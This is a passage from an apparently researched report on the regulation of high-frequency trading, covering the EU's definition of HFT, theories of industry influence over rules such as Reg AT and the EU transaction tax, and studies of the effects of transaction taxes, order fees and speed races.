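A firm whose algorithms make markets must sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting prices for a specified part of the trading day. Spanbroek had called an earlier version of this rule "suicidal", because it seemed to require quotes all day whatever the market was doing. HFT firms must also record every order in time sequence, including those they cancel. Each algorithmic order carries a label that identifies the program behind it, so investigators can trace a disruption to its source.

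Most of these rules are safeguards, and the authorization requirement has had little effect of its own. In its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found that no firm had needed authorization solely because of high-frequency trading. Fast firms usually trade directly on an exchange, and that alone already required authorization.

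Ferber nonetheless presented the result as a success. In an interview in efinancelab quarterly's *MiFID II* (2014), he predicted that circuit breakers and tick sizes would "slow down HFT considerably" and rule out flash crashes in Europe. A larger tick size gives traders fewer reasons to change a quote, but a circuit breaker has no effect on an ordinary day. HFT still made up about 60 percent of share trading in 2018 and 2019, and in May 2022 a Citigroup trader's mistaken order made Nordic share prices plunge for several minutes.

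The law also left supervision to national authorities, which hold different views of HFT. A Dutch regulator told Karremans and Schoeller that without fast traders "it could be a quite empty market", while an Italian regulator stressed that HFT made abuse hard to detect. Both said they had not yet seen the rules applied differently across countries.

### The dispute over the definition

FIA EPTA thought HFT was impossible to define because it was only a faster way of carrying out old strategies such as market making and arbitrage. The Parliament's definition covered firms that traded very fast with their own money and met two of five conditions, such as canceling more than 20 percent of their orders or closing most positions within the day. The final law instead followed the German definition, which requires a connection designed to minimize delays, a system that handles orders without human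 intervention, and a high rate of messages (new orders, changes and cancellations).

Lawmakers left it to the Commission to decide what counted as a high rate. ESMA's members could not agree, so they offered three tests:

- an average of at least two messages a second in any one security
- the same, or at least four messages a second across all securities on an exchange
- orders that the firm changes or cancels sooner than most other traders on the exchange do

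In April 2016 the Commission chose the second test. Four messages a second comes to 122,400 over a trading day of eight and a half hours. A bank could reach that number by sending one message every 100 seconds in each of 400 shares, which is not a high rate for any one share. Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading* reported that Ferber welcomed the decision but warned that the regime would fail "if the calibration goes wrong".

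Critics thought the definition of high-frequency trading (HFT) was too broad. Drawing on a blog post by Benoît Lallemand of Finance Watch, the Dutch research group SOMO argued in *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading* that the definition covered "over 90%" of all financial traders. SOMO argued that governments would not adopt strict rules for HFT because those rules would now punish ordinary traders too. It called this a success for the industry's lobbyists, and noted that a Dutch official who supervised HFT had gone to work for the main HFT trade body.

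SOMO gave no source for the 90 percent, and the available figures do not support it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016) reports ESMA's trial of two of the tests on 181 firms. The first test identified 16 of them, or 9 percent, as HFT firms. The third identified between 84 and 145, or 46 to 80 percent, depending on the threshold. ESMA had counted 118 HFT firms based on their main business and whether they placed servers beside an exchange's. The Commission adopted the second test. Nobody measured how many firms it would identify, but the number must be at least as high as for the first.

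According to later data, typically 42 to 60 percent of members on the EU's largest exchanges had notified regulators of algorithmic trading of any kind. The share using HFT, a subset of algorithmic trading, should be no higher, although ESMA cautioned that the notifications might be incomplete. SOMO's "all financial traders" would also include many people and firms that do not trade by algorithm.

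SOMO had better grounds for calling the definition broad. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) found that HFT made up 24 or 43 percent of the value of share trading, depending on how it was identified. Both figures are well below the 60 percent that exchanges later reported under the legal definition, though the samples and years differ.

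The resting time had disappeared from the law more than two years before the Commission settled the definition of high-frequency trading, and it would have applied to every order anyway, so the broad definition did not defeat it. SOMO itself wrote that rules against abusive trading would have made a definition unnecessary. It is also not clear that the industry wanted a broad definition. Most respondents to ESMA's consultation, including many banks and exchanges, preferred the first test, and some thought even two messages a second was too low a threshold. The Commission favored the second test because the law was meant to bring as many high-frequency firms as possible under supervision. A broad definition serves that purpose well, but it would make a future tax or speed limit on "high-frequency traders" harder to target.

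### Changes since 2018

ESMA reviewed the rules in 2021 and proposed no substantial revision. Most of those it consulted were satisfied, and many pointed out that European markets had worked well during the Covid-19 turmoil.

Under an amendment passed in 2024, exchanges must now be able to halt trading in an emergency as well as after a sharp price move. Member countries had until September 2025 to write the amendment into national law. In October 2025 the Commission postponed a long list of unfinished technical standards to simplify its work. These included a revision of the standard for exchanges' records of orders, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review*. Neither step changed the definition of HFT or brought back the resting time.

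## The view that the industry's power decided the outcome

European lawmakers dropped the minimum resting time in private negotiations, and the CFTC narrowed and then withdrew Reg AT after exchanges and trading firms objected. Many political scientists and campaigners argue that both outcomes happened because financial firms are powerful enough to stop rules that would cost them money.

Kalaitzake (2015), in *Political capture by the financial industry*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Firms have instrumental power when they lobby, ideological power when officials already share their belief in open markets, and structural power when governments fear that money will leave the country. Structural power can work even if nobody lobbies, because ministers can guess how investors would react. On this view, firms need only create enough doubt to delay a rule until its supporters lose interest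 or agree to exemptions, which they can do without bribing anyone or even winning the argument.

### How a small industry could prevail

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one. If a rule cost ten trading firms $50 million a year each and saved 50 million investors $10 a year each, the gains would equal the losses. But every firm would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while each investor would have too little at stake to justify even reading the proposal.

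According to Kalaitzake, the financial industry reports spending €120 million a year on lobbying the EU, employs more than 1,700 lobbyists, and outspends other interests by 30 to 1. These figures don't measure whether the lobbying worked. Olson's theory also fits Reg AT, which few people outside the industry had heard of, better than it fits the European transaction tax. Polls found majorities for the tax in 24 of the EU's 27 member countries, and trade unions and other groups campaigned for it.

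Regulators also depend on firms for information. To predict how a rule would affect spreads, an agency may need data and technical knowledge that only traders and exchanges have. Heritier (2023), in *Financial markets regulation*, describes a dilemma in which a government needs competent private firms to help it regulate, but their competence makes them harder to control. Heritier did not find that this had distorted the EU's technical standards on HFT, and was more concerned about differences in how national authorities supervised firms. The American fee pilot is a better example. The SEC tried to collect its own evidence on rebates, but the exchanges that paid them persuaded a court to stop the pilot.

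Officials who have worked in the industry, or hope to, may favor it. Philip Johnson, a lawyer for the Chicago Board of Trade, helped draft the 1974 law that created the CFTC, including wording broad enough to cover futures on stock indexes. He became the agency's chair in 1981. The CFTC then allowed futures that settle in cash, which made index futures practical, and Johnson negotiated the accord that kept them under the CFTC's authority. In 2021 Heath Tarbert, who had chaired the CFTC when it withdrew Reg AT, joined the high-frequency trading firm Citadel Securities. A Dutch regulator who was an expert in preparing technical standards became secretary general of an HFT lobby group, a move that SOMO criticized.

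Johnson pursued the same aim in both jobs, so that case is fairly strong evidence. A later job is weaker evidence, because it does not show that an official did anything to earn it. Tarbert's two Republican colleagues voted the same way he did on Reg AT. Experience in finance also does not always make officials lenient. Gary Gensler, whose SEC proposed some of the most ambitious rules for fast trading firms, had been a partner at Goldman Sachs.

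Firms can also threaten to move. A government cannot easily test such a threat without risking jobs and tax revenue, so the threat may work even if trading would not go abroad. The European Commission tried to weaken this threat by basing the transaction tax partly on who was trading. Kalaitzake points out that a firm could then have escaped the tax only by giving up business with the participating countries, which would have been very unprofitable. French leaders still worried that Paris would lose business.

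Finally, opponents have many chances to stop a proposal and need to succeed only once. An American rule faces about five hurdles between the staff's first draft and a possible lawsuit. If it had an 80 percent chance of clearing each one, and the chances were independent, it would have a 33 percent chance of clearing them all. A European tax faces a simpler obstacle, the unanimity rule, which Randall (2019) emphasizes in a thesis on the transaction tax. One government could block the tax for its own reasons, without any lobbying.

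These obstacles help explain why so many proposals fail, but not why safeguards survive more often, since safeguards face most of the same obstacles. The obstacles also usually protect existing rules from repeal, although the New York Stock Exchange's collar had no such protection.

### The campaign against the European transaction tax

Kalaitzake (2017), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts?*, studied how the financial industry fought the EU's tax. The industry seemed unlikely to win, because the Commission, the European Parliament, leading governments and most of the public supported the tax. Financial associations pressed for exemptions for different parts of the industry, and each exemption narrowed the tax. Many firms belonged to several associations, which helped keep the associations' messages consistent.

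In mid-2013 the associations appealed to central banks, warning that the tax would interfere with monetary policy. The heads of the German, British, French and Spanish central banks soon criticized the tax in public, and the European Central Bank offered to help redesign it. Christian Noyer, who led the French central bank, was also a director of Europlace, which promotes Paris as a financial center and was rallying French businesses against the tax.

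The financial industry also found allies among manufacturers. *How the financial industry mobilized against the European Financial Transaction Tax* (Kastner, 2017) draws on interviews with lobbyists in Brussels and London, a Commission official and a campaigner. One lobbyist said that an objection from Siemens carried weight, whereas "When Deutsche Bank complains, people say it must be good." Siemens and Bayer both spoke out against the tax in May 2013. Industrial companies had their own reason to oppose it, since they feared it would raise their borrowing costs.

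That month Goldman Sachs estimated that the tax would cost banks €170 billion, five times the €34 billion a year that the Commission expected to raise from everyone. The gap was so large that the two estimates probably rested on very different assumptions about how much trading would continue. A minister without independent experts would have struggled to judge between them.

The French government then turned against a broad tax on derivatives, even though derivatives would have provided more than two-thirds of the expected revenue. President François Hollande was trying to repair relations with business, and the French financial industry feared for Paris as a financial centre. France's reversal is Kalaitzake's best evidence that the campaign mattered, because a leading supporter changed its position while the rule requiring unanimity stayed the same.

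The evidence that finance decided the outcome is weaker. Central bankers and manufacturers may have disliked the tax before anybody lobbied them. Kalaitzake also accepts that the tax failed partly because governments find it hard to coordinate and have different national interests, and because regulators tend to be cautious. A study of one failed tax cannot show how often the same tactics fail.

### What public attention changes

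The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has most influence over issues that voters do not follow, which he calls "quiet politics". On these issues, politicians have little to fear from siding with an industry, and they rely on experts who often work for it. When the public pays attention, business has to find allies and show that its demands would benefit others too.

The history of the New York Stock Exchange's collar fits this theory. The exchange proposed it amid public anger at program trading and repealed it seventeen years later, when few people were paying attention. *Influence, affluence and media salience* tested the theory more systematically, using 183 surveys of lobbyists about 41 EU policy issues. Richer groups had more influence, but how much their money helped depended on media coverage. The evidence came from lobbyists, who may misjudge their own influence.

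The transaction tax fits Culpepper's argument poorly, because the public was paying attention and the industry still got much of what it wanted. Kastner explains this partly by timing. Financial firms were reluctant to oppose the tax openly while memories of the crisis were fresh. They attacked it between March and June 2013, when public interest was fading, and stressed the costs to savers and ordinary companies.

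In another case, public attention helped one group of financial firms against another. For *Lobbying under Pressure*, Woll (2013) interviewed about a dozen lobbyists and officials on the EU's 2010 directive on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. Britain, where managers ran 76 percent of Europe's hedge fund assets, fought for light rules. Both the British financial industry and the government's own belief in free markets favored such rules, so Britain's position does not show which of them moved the government.

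France is more informative because its financial firms disagreed. Its banks and private equity firms had reasons to want light rules, but its retail investment funds already followed strict EU rules and wanted their hedge fund rivals to bear the same costs. The French government backed the retail funds' main demand, which was to keep offshore funds from selling throughout the EU. This suited President Nicolas Sarkozy, who wanted to face voters as a critic of unregulated finance and needed Germany as an ally. Woll concludes that public attention changed which lobbyists the government listened to, but did not make lobbying less important.

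Hedge fund managers were rich but not skilled at politics. One business representative compared them to "a bunch of frightened sparrows trying to stop a steam-roller". The managers won concessions, including the removal of a proposed cap on borrowing, but the directive passed. The directive and the transaction tax had both been in the news and faced rich opponents, but one important difference is that a single government could block the tax and not the directive.

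### Exchanges, banks and high-frequency traders

Walter Mattli, a political scientist at Oxford, focuses more on how exchanges treat their best customers. Exchanges enforce many trading rules, but they also compete for business from the firms that trade most. In Heritier's summary, this competition leads exchanges to offer large traders privileged data feeds and special order types. An exchange that spends more on policing its market bears the full cost, but its rivals also benefit when investors become more trusting.

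If Mattli is right, the CFTC took a risk when it replaced Reg AT with principles for exchanges to apply. Exchanges probably have strong reasons to keep their systems running, as Tarbert argued, because an exchange that breaks down loses business. But that incentive does not protect slower traders, since an exchange can gain business by favoring fast ones.

However, high-frequency traders were not always powerful. For *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?*, MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues (2020) interviewed 321 people in the markets, about two-thirds of them in New York and Chicago. In the 1990s the first HFT firms were small challengers to the dealers who dominated trading in Nasdaq stocks. The SEC wanted more competition, so it made electronic trading venues easier to set up. It later set the minimum change in a stock's price at one cent, despite fierce opposition from established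 firms. These rules helped HFT grow, although the researchers found no sign that the SEC intended this.

Something similar happened in Europe, where a 2004 directive ended national rules that forced share trades onto national exchanges. By 2011, with help from American HFT firms, a new venue called Chi-X traded more shares than any established exchange. Regulators in both places overrode some of the most powerful firms in finance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry always wins.

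Banks trade European government bonds with each other mainly on an electronic platform called MTS. HFT firms asked to join in 2006, and the platform's chief executive mentioned the talks to the Financial Times. One interviewee said that bankers "literally went berserk", that some threatened to stop using MTS, and that several of its executives lost their jobs as a result. HFT firms were still shut out when MacKenzie and colleagues published their research.

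This exclusion restricts who can use automated trading, and it has lasted longer than most of the rules that governments proposed. It survived because it suited the banks and did not trouble governments, which rely on those banks to bid at every sale of new bonds. If a finance ministry let in HFT firms, bidding might become less profitable for the banks, and some might stop. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest that banks have "infrastructural power" because a government needs them to do its own work. But they also cite Culpepper's warning that such power is hard to identify when business and government want the same thing. Debt officials told them that the existing system worked and needed no change, which may have been the officials' own judgment rather than a result of the banks' power.

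Two rival US bond-trading platforms each feared losing business to the other, and both let HFT firms in before the banks realized how formidable these new competitors were. By 2015, eight of the ten largest traders on the main platform were HFT firms. The banks were more worried about losing their position between the market and their customers. A start-up called Direct Match planned to launch in 2016 and let those customers trade directly with each other. About a week before the launch, the bank that had agreed to process its trades withdrew, citing conflicts of interest, and Direct Match never opened.

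### What 50 European rules show

Case studies tend to cover dramatic fights. To find a broader pattern, Jerić's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Political Economy of Finance* (2020), collected 200 rules issued by ESMA and its predecessor from consultations held between 2004 and 2016. The rules drew 7,873 submissions from firms, associations and others. For the statistical analysis, Jerić used 50 randomly chosen rules and the 1,369 submissions about them. He scored each submission from 1 (supporting a much weaker rule) to 5 (supporting a much stricter one), and recorded whether each final rule was weaker than the proposal, unchanged or stricter.

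Regulators tended to move in the direction the letter writers wanted. When the letters' average score was one point higher, regulators were about 15 percentage points less likely to weaken the rule and about 14 points more likely to make it stricter. The scores of financial firms' letters predicted the outcome better than those of other groups' letters. The number of participants, the presence of the largest banks, the complexity of the proposal and the amount of press coverage made no statistically significant difference in the full models. But a study of 50 rules could easily miss a moderate effect, so this is only weak evidence against the theory of quiet politics.

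The averages in the thesis imply that regulators weakened 13 of the 50 rules, made 12 stricter and left 25 roughly as proposed. If the industry dominated the regulators, they would probably have weakened many more. But regulators may have written mild proposals because they expected opposition. The data begin with the published proposal, so they cannot show whether this happened, and they omit any restriction that officials were afraid to propose.

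Jerić concludes that rules get weaker when the industry is united and stricter when it is divided. The score does not directly measure how united the industry is. Two letters that both score 3 have the same average as one that scores 1 and one that scores 5, but only the second pair disagrees. Jerić considered measuring the spread of the scores instead, but rejected this because firms united in support of a proposal would then look the same as firms united against it.

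The thesis also includes three case studies, none of them about HFT. Banks and fund managers were united against a plan to make trading in bonds and derivatives more transparent, and regulators had to rely heavily on the industry's data. The number of derivatives covered fell from 475 to 51. The industry was divided over a rule that made fund managers pay separately for brokers' research, because large managers could bear the cost more easily than small ones, and that rule became stricter. In the third case, a dispute over trading away from public exchanges, exchanges and banks appeared to be opponents, but Jerić classed them as united, partly because their ownership overlapped. When deciding whether an industry is united takes this much judgment, a theory based on unity can be made to fit too many outcomes.

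### When the industry disagreed

Firms were often divided over automated trading as well. New York and Chicago fought because restrictions on index arbitrage in New York made Chicago's index futures less useful to traders. Congress's decision in 1990 to leave regulation of those futures with the CFTC was a victory for Chicago rather than for finance as a whole.

Exchanges and fast traders also disagreed. In 2019 some futures exchanges planned "speed bumps", short delays meant to reduce the fastest traders' advantage. In *'Flash Boys' Speed Bump for Futures Exchanges*, Qi (2019), speaking for the high-frequency trading firm Domeyard, called the idea ineffective and a "publicity stunt".

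Four cases in which firms' positions are fairly clear allow a rough test of Jerić's theory.

| Restriction or rule | Firms in favor | Firms against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange collar | The exchange; later, Neuberger Berman | Chicago Mercantile Exchange; large investment banks | Adopted in 1990, repealed in 2007 |
| SEC transaction fee pilot | Mutual funds; Investors Exchange | New York Stock Exchange; Nasdaq; Cboe | Adopted in 2018, struck down in 2020 |
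| Reg AT | None prominent | Exchanges; trading firms; trade associations | Narrowed in 2016, withdrawn in 2020 |
| Exclusion of HFT from MTS | Banks | HFT firms | Still in force in 2020 |

The theory explains which measures were adopted better than it explains what happened to them later. The three measures with support inside the industry took effect or won approval, and the one without it did not. But the fee pilot lost in court despite support from mutual funds, and the exchange, the collar's most important supporter, later withdrew its support. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that it is more useful to ask which firms opposed a rule and who could block it than to ask whether "the industry" opposed it.

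### Telling influence from a good argument

Lobbyists usually bring arguments, some of which are right. When an official drops a rule after meeting a trading firm, a record of the meeting doesn't show whether the official gave in to pressure or learned something.

To test this view, it would help to list every proposal on automated trading, including those that passed, and measure how hard firms fought each one. Lobbying might explain the outcomes if firms fought hardest against the rules that failed, but not if they fought just as hard against the rules that passed. At least some rules passed despite similar opposition. Most of the letters about the collar in 1990 opposed it, but the SEC let it proceed.

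In two cases, the industry got more than its best argument justified. The danger of stale quotes was a strong argument against a minimum resting time, but it did not apply to Steve Grob's compromise, a wait before posting a new quote, which lawmakers also did not adopt. The danger of leaks was a good reason to require a subpoena for source code, but the CFTC also gave up on registering trading firms. This suggests industry influence but does not prove it, since the European negotiators may have traded the resting-time clause for something else, and the CFTC's Republicans had their own objections to new rules.

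Supporters of HFT firms said that the firms narrowed spreads and made trading more efficient in shares, and the firms said they would do the same in European government bonds. The argument helped protect them from restrictions in the stock market, but it did not get them into MTS, where the banks opposed them. It probably mattered who their opponents were, and perhaps the stakes mattered too, because a finance ministry that loses its bidders may be unable to borrow.

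## The view that the restrictions were poor remedies

Many of the restrictions may have failed because they would have done more harm than good. Bell (2015) argues this about restrictions on high-frequency trading in *Beyond Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, and credits such trading with narrower spreads, lower costs and more accurate prices. Bell also doubts that new restrictions would solve the problems of slow public data and prices that differ between exchanges, because regulators had struggled with both since the 1970s, long before high-frequency trading existed.

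Bell thinks a new rule can only "move the advantage around". If the minimum price change is large, many traders quote the same price, and the fastest gets to the front of the queue. A smaller minimum favors ordinary investors, who can then offer a slightly better price. Bell would prefer that firms report errors confidentially to a neutral body, as airline crews do.

Opponents of other restrictions also argued that traders would adapt or leave. They said a tax in one country would send trading to another, and a curb on index arbitrage would not restrict any other strategy.

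There is good evidence that automation made trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange replaced manually updated quotes with automatic ones. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the switch to show that more algorithmic trading made the market more liquid, as Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) recount in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Firms were then competing over thousandths of a second or longer, so the early savings are weaker evidence for the value of the later race over millionths.

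Economists look for natural experiments to find out what a restriction does. They take a rule that covered some stocks but not others and compare how the two groups changed after it took effect.

### What transaction taxes did

The IDC, which represents directors of American investment funds, cites Sweden as a warning against transaction taxes. From January 1984 the buyer and the seller of a Swedish share each paid 0.5 percent, so an investor who bought and later sold a share paid about 1 percent in all. The government doubled the rate in July 1986. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied 1980 to 1987 and found that share prices and turnover fell but volatility did not. After the 1986 increase, much of the trading moved to London. Barr and Sellin, two economists at Sweden's central bank, report in *Throwing sand in the gears* that trading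 also went to New York and Oslo.

In 1989 Sweden began taxing trades in bonds and short-term government debt, at rates of no more than 0.015 percent. Turnover in the money market fell from 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989, and Barr and Sellin blame the tax for much of the fall. The market for options on interest rates disappeared, and one of the country's two options exchanges closed. Parliament abolished this part of the tax after fifteen months. When the government proposed ending the tax on shares as well, it cited the harm to small investors and smaller companies, and the need to compete with other European exchanges. Its budget was also balanced by then, so it could spare the revenue.

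Barr and Sellin tested whether the tax affected volatility, using daily share prices from 1975 to 1995. With a standard statistical model, the tax seemed to make share prices more volatile and government debt prices less volatile. Both results disappeared when they allowed for extreme days being more common in markets than a bell curve implies. They found no sign that the tax had calmed the markets, as Tobin's followers hoped, or disturbed them, as some opponents feared.

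The Swedish government wanted revenue from the tax, and trade unions resented the high pay in finance. Calming the market was never the main purpose. Barr and Sellin concede that for anyone who thinks the financial industry is too big, the tax was a very efficient way to shrink it. The Swedish rate on shares was many times higher than those in most later proposals. The episode is strong evidence against a high tax that investors can avoid by using a foreign broker, and weaker evidence against one like Britain's stamp duty.

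France's 2012 tax gave economists a better test because it covered only large French companies. *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity* compared their shares with those of smaller French companies and foreign companies also traded on Euronext. The tax reduced trading but had no significant effect on price impact, which is how far a trade moves the price against the person making it. Volatility fell in the second half of 2012, but by similar proportions for taxed and untaxed shares, according to a summary by the Paris School of Economics, which suggests that the tax didn't cause the fall.

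Colliard and Hoffmann (2017) were more critical in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*. They concluded that the fall in trading had made shares less liquid, and found no support for the theory that a tax improves a market by driving out the wrong traders. They also found that shares passed from short-term to long-term investors, roughly as Keynes had wanted.

Relatively little trading disappeared. The European Central Bank put the drop on Euronext at about 10 percent in its *Financial Stability Review* (2013). Over the tax's first 20 months, turnover fell by 9.2 percent in French shares and 2.8 percent in other European shares, according to a Credit Suisse report described by Markets Media. Much of the effect may have been temporary. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) found in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* that investors had reacted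 before the tax began. After allowing for such short-run effects, they found only weak evidence that the decline in trading lasted or that volatility fell.

The same Credit Suisse report looked at Italy, which taxed off-exchange trades at twice the rate of exchange trades. Private trading fell after the tax began in March 2013, but trading on exchanges and similar platforms did not grow enough to make up for the drop. Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, examined Italian shares from 2011 to 2013 and found that the tax had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility.

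These mild results come from taxes that exempted market makers and anyone who bought and sold the same number of shares in a day. They suggest that a modest tax on longer-term investors does little damage, but they don't show what would happen if a government taxed high-frequency traders on every trade, as the European Commission and several American bills proposed.

### What fees on orders did

In 2012 authorities in Canada, Italy and Norway began charging traders who sent many orders, which gave economists evidence on the fastest firms.

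Canada's market regulator had recovered its costs by charging for each trade. On April 1 it began charging for every message as well, including new orders, changes and cancellations. The fee was small, at about 22 cents per thousand messages, but market makers' profits were also small. A typical order of 200 shares earned a rebate of about 63 cents when somebody traded against it. A firm that sent a thousand messages for each such trade would have lost about a third of the rebate to the new fee. Firms also could not work out the fee in advance, because it depended on how many messages everybody else sent.

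Getco, a large high-frequency market maker, had warned the regulator that firms would update their quotes less often and widen their spreads to compensate for the risk. Malinova and colleagues found that this happened, with the number of messages dropping by 30 percent and spreads widening by 9 percent. Institutions paid more to trade immediately, but small investors did not. A later version of the research, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, again found that spreads widened, by 13 percent, but that small investors also paid 9 percent more.

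Large investors, by contrast, paid less for larger trades after the fee and more for smaller ones. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, examined about 1.2 million institutional trades in Canada between January 2012 and June 2013. After the fee, the fixed part of a trade's cost rose by about three basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the part that grows with the size of the trade fell by about 15 percent. The two effects canceled out at about $2 million, where three basis points is $600.

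Korajczyk and Murphy's explanation is that fast market makers can tell when somebody is working through a large order. A market maker that has just bought from a big seller wants to get rid of the shares, so it starts selling in competition with its own customer. These firms reversed 21.6 percent of a moderate position in an ordinary 15-minute period, and 32.4 percent while a large institutional trade was under way. The fee made it more expensive to keep adjusting orders. Investors with a record of profitable trades benefited most, since their price impact fell by 28 percent. Bell could fairly say that the fee moved the advantage from some traders to others, but some of it went to pension and mutual funds, which trade for millions of ordinary savers.

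Milan's exchange introduced its fee on April 2, 2012, reportedly at the request of Italy's market regulator. It charged firms that sent more than 100 orders per trade. Suppose a firm sent 600,000 orders in a day and made 2,000 trades. The first 200,000 orders would have been free, and the other 400,000 would have cost 1 cent each, or €4,000 in total. But the exchange capped the charge at €1,000 a day.

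*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from five other countries, for two months before and after the fee began. Spreads did not change, despite FIA EPTA's complaint that the Italian rule had widened them. But depth, the amount on offer at the quoted prices, fell by about 20 percent at the best price and 30 percent across the best five. Price impact rose by about 45 percent, and turnover fell by about 10 percent.

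The Milan results are large for such a small fee, which probably affected only a handful of firms. Friederich and Payne suspect that those firms cut their orders to avoid provoking the regulator into harsher action. If they are right, the results reflect that fear as well as the fee itself. The effects may also have been temporary, since Capelle-Blancard followed Italian shares for longer and found no meaningful effect from the fee.

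Traders in Milan could easily have moved to rival platforms, which did not charge the fee. But when Friederich and Payne added up the orders on all platforms, the loss of depth was nearly as large as on the main exchange alone. Unlike the Swedish investors, who moved their trading elsewhere, the market makers seem to have offered less everywhere, perhaps because their quotes on other platforms depended on the main exchange.

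Oslo's exchange introduced its own fee in September 2012, charging firms that averaged more than 70 orders per trade over a month. It did not count orders that stayed open for more than a second or improved on the best price. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare the fee to a toll on a crowded road, which is meant to change drivers' habits more than to raise money. The busiest firms sent fewer orders per trade, but depth, spreads and volatility stayed about the same, so the fee brought investors no measurable benefit. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the lack of measurable harm to the exemptions, which spared the orders that other investors found useful.

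In India, by contrast, a fee without exemptions had more effect than one with them. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, studied two fees on futures and options at the country's National Stock Exchange. The exchange introduced the first because orders were overloading its computers, and charged it on all orders. Liquidity improved because market makers lost less money to faster traders, though some traders moved their busiest strategies to the market for the underlying shares, where there was no fee. The regulator imposed the second fee after public concern about algorithms. This fee exempted market makers and any order within 1 percent of the last price, and it had almost no effect.

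Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a fee works best when it addresses a specific problem. India's experience with overloaded computers fits that conclusion, but a few episodes in markets at different stages of development can also be consistent with other theories. India has kept its fee but narrowed it. In February 2026 the regulator exempted option orders within 40 percent or within 20 rupees of the last traded price, and orders from designated market makers.

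### What the New York collar did

The New York Stock Exchange's collar was a test of the claim that singling out one strategy is pointless. Overdahl and McMillan (1997) studied what happened after the collar took effect on volatile days. Index arbitrage fell sharply, so traders had not found an easy way around the rule. But stock and futures prices still moved together, though gaps between them took longer to close. Overdahl and McMillan suggest that news reached the stock market by other routes. For example, a fund manager who sees futures fall may offer less for shares. The average spread on S&P 500 stocks did not change.

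Critics and defenders of program trading had both expected the collar to have a larger effect. Critics thought that arbitrage carried panic from Chicago to New York, but prices in the two markets continued to follow each other without much arbitrage. Defenders had warned that prices would stop moving together. In 1999, two years after the study, the SEC still worried that the collar might "disconnect" the two markets and impose unnecessary costs. Price gaps did close more slowly, which gave that worry some support, but the spreads did not support it.

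The study measured trading costs and the link between the markets, so it does not settle whether the collar calmed prices.

### Speed races and deliberate delays

Other research favors slowing markets down. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the speed race to the way exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news breaks, market makers rush to cancel their stale quotes, and other fast firms rush to trade against those quotes. Even if everyone sees the news at the same instant, one order has to be processed first, so firms can profit from being slightly faster than everyone else.

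The paper's main example is the S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When the futures price rises, the fund is briefly too cheap. The typical opportunity to profit from this gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it remained just as profitable, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed. Firms had spent heavily on faster equipment to compete for the same profits, which were worth about $75 million a year for this pair alone.

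Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A market maker would usually have time to withdraw a stale quote before the next auction. If it failed to do so, the fast firms would have to outbid each other for the shares, and the gain would go to the seller instead of the quickest buyer.

Aquilina and colleagues measured how much these races cost investors. Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late to win a race, so the researchers obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones. A typical large stock had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and earned about £2. But races made up about 22 percent of trading in these stocks, and six firms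 won more than four-fifths of them.

The races worked like a tax of about half a basis point on other trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending them would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They got these figures by extrapolating from one exchange and assuming that market makers would pass on their savings. Budish, a coauthor, had also proposed the auctions that would end the races. Still, this is the best measurement critics of high-frequency trading have of one of its costs.

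Some restrictions were poor remedies for the cost that races to trade on stale quotes impose on investors. A transaction tax of 0.1 percent would cost investors about 20 times as much as the races do, although the government would at least receive the money. A minimum resting time would make the races worse by keeping stale quotes open longer.

Some exchanges have slowed trading voluntarily. The Investors Exchange delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, less than a thousandth of the half-second resting time that the European Parliament wanted. In June 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying some orders for French and German stock options, and by February 2022 it had extended the delay to all its stock and index options. An exchange that chooses to slow trading must expect to gain at least as much business as it loses.

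Economists disagree about whether delays benefit other investors. The Canadian trading platform TSX Alpha introduced its own delay. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others that found trading conditions got worse on Alpha and on rival platforms. A later study by Anderson and others found that liquidity improved slightly but that Alpha lost a significant share of the market. Delays differ in which orders they hold up, so a delay that works at one exchange may not work at another.

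### Ordinary days and crashes

All of these studies measure the cost of trading on ordinary days better than they measure the risk of a crash. A few months of data contain millions of trades but usually no crash. Barr and Sellin had two decades of Swedish prices but left out October 1987 because those few extreme days would have distorted the results.

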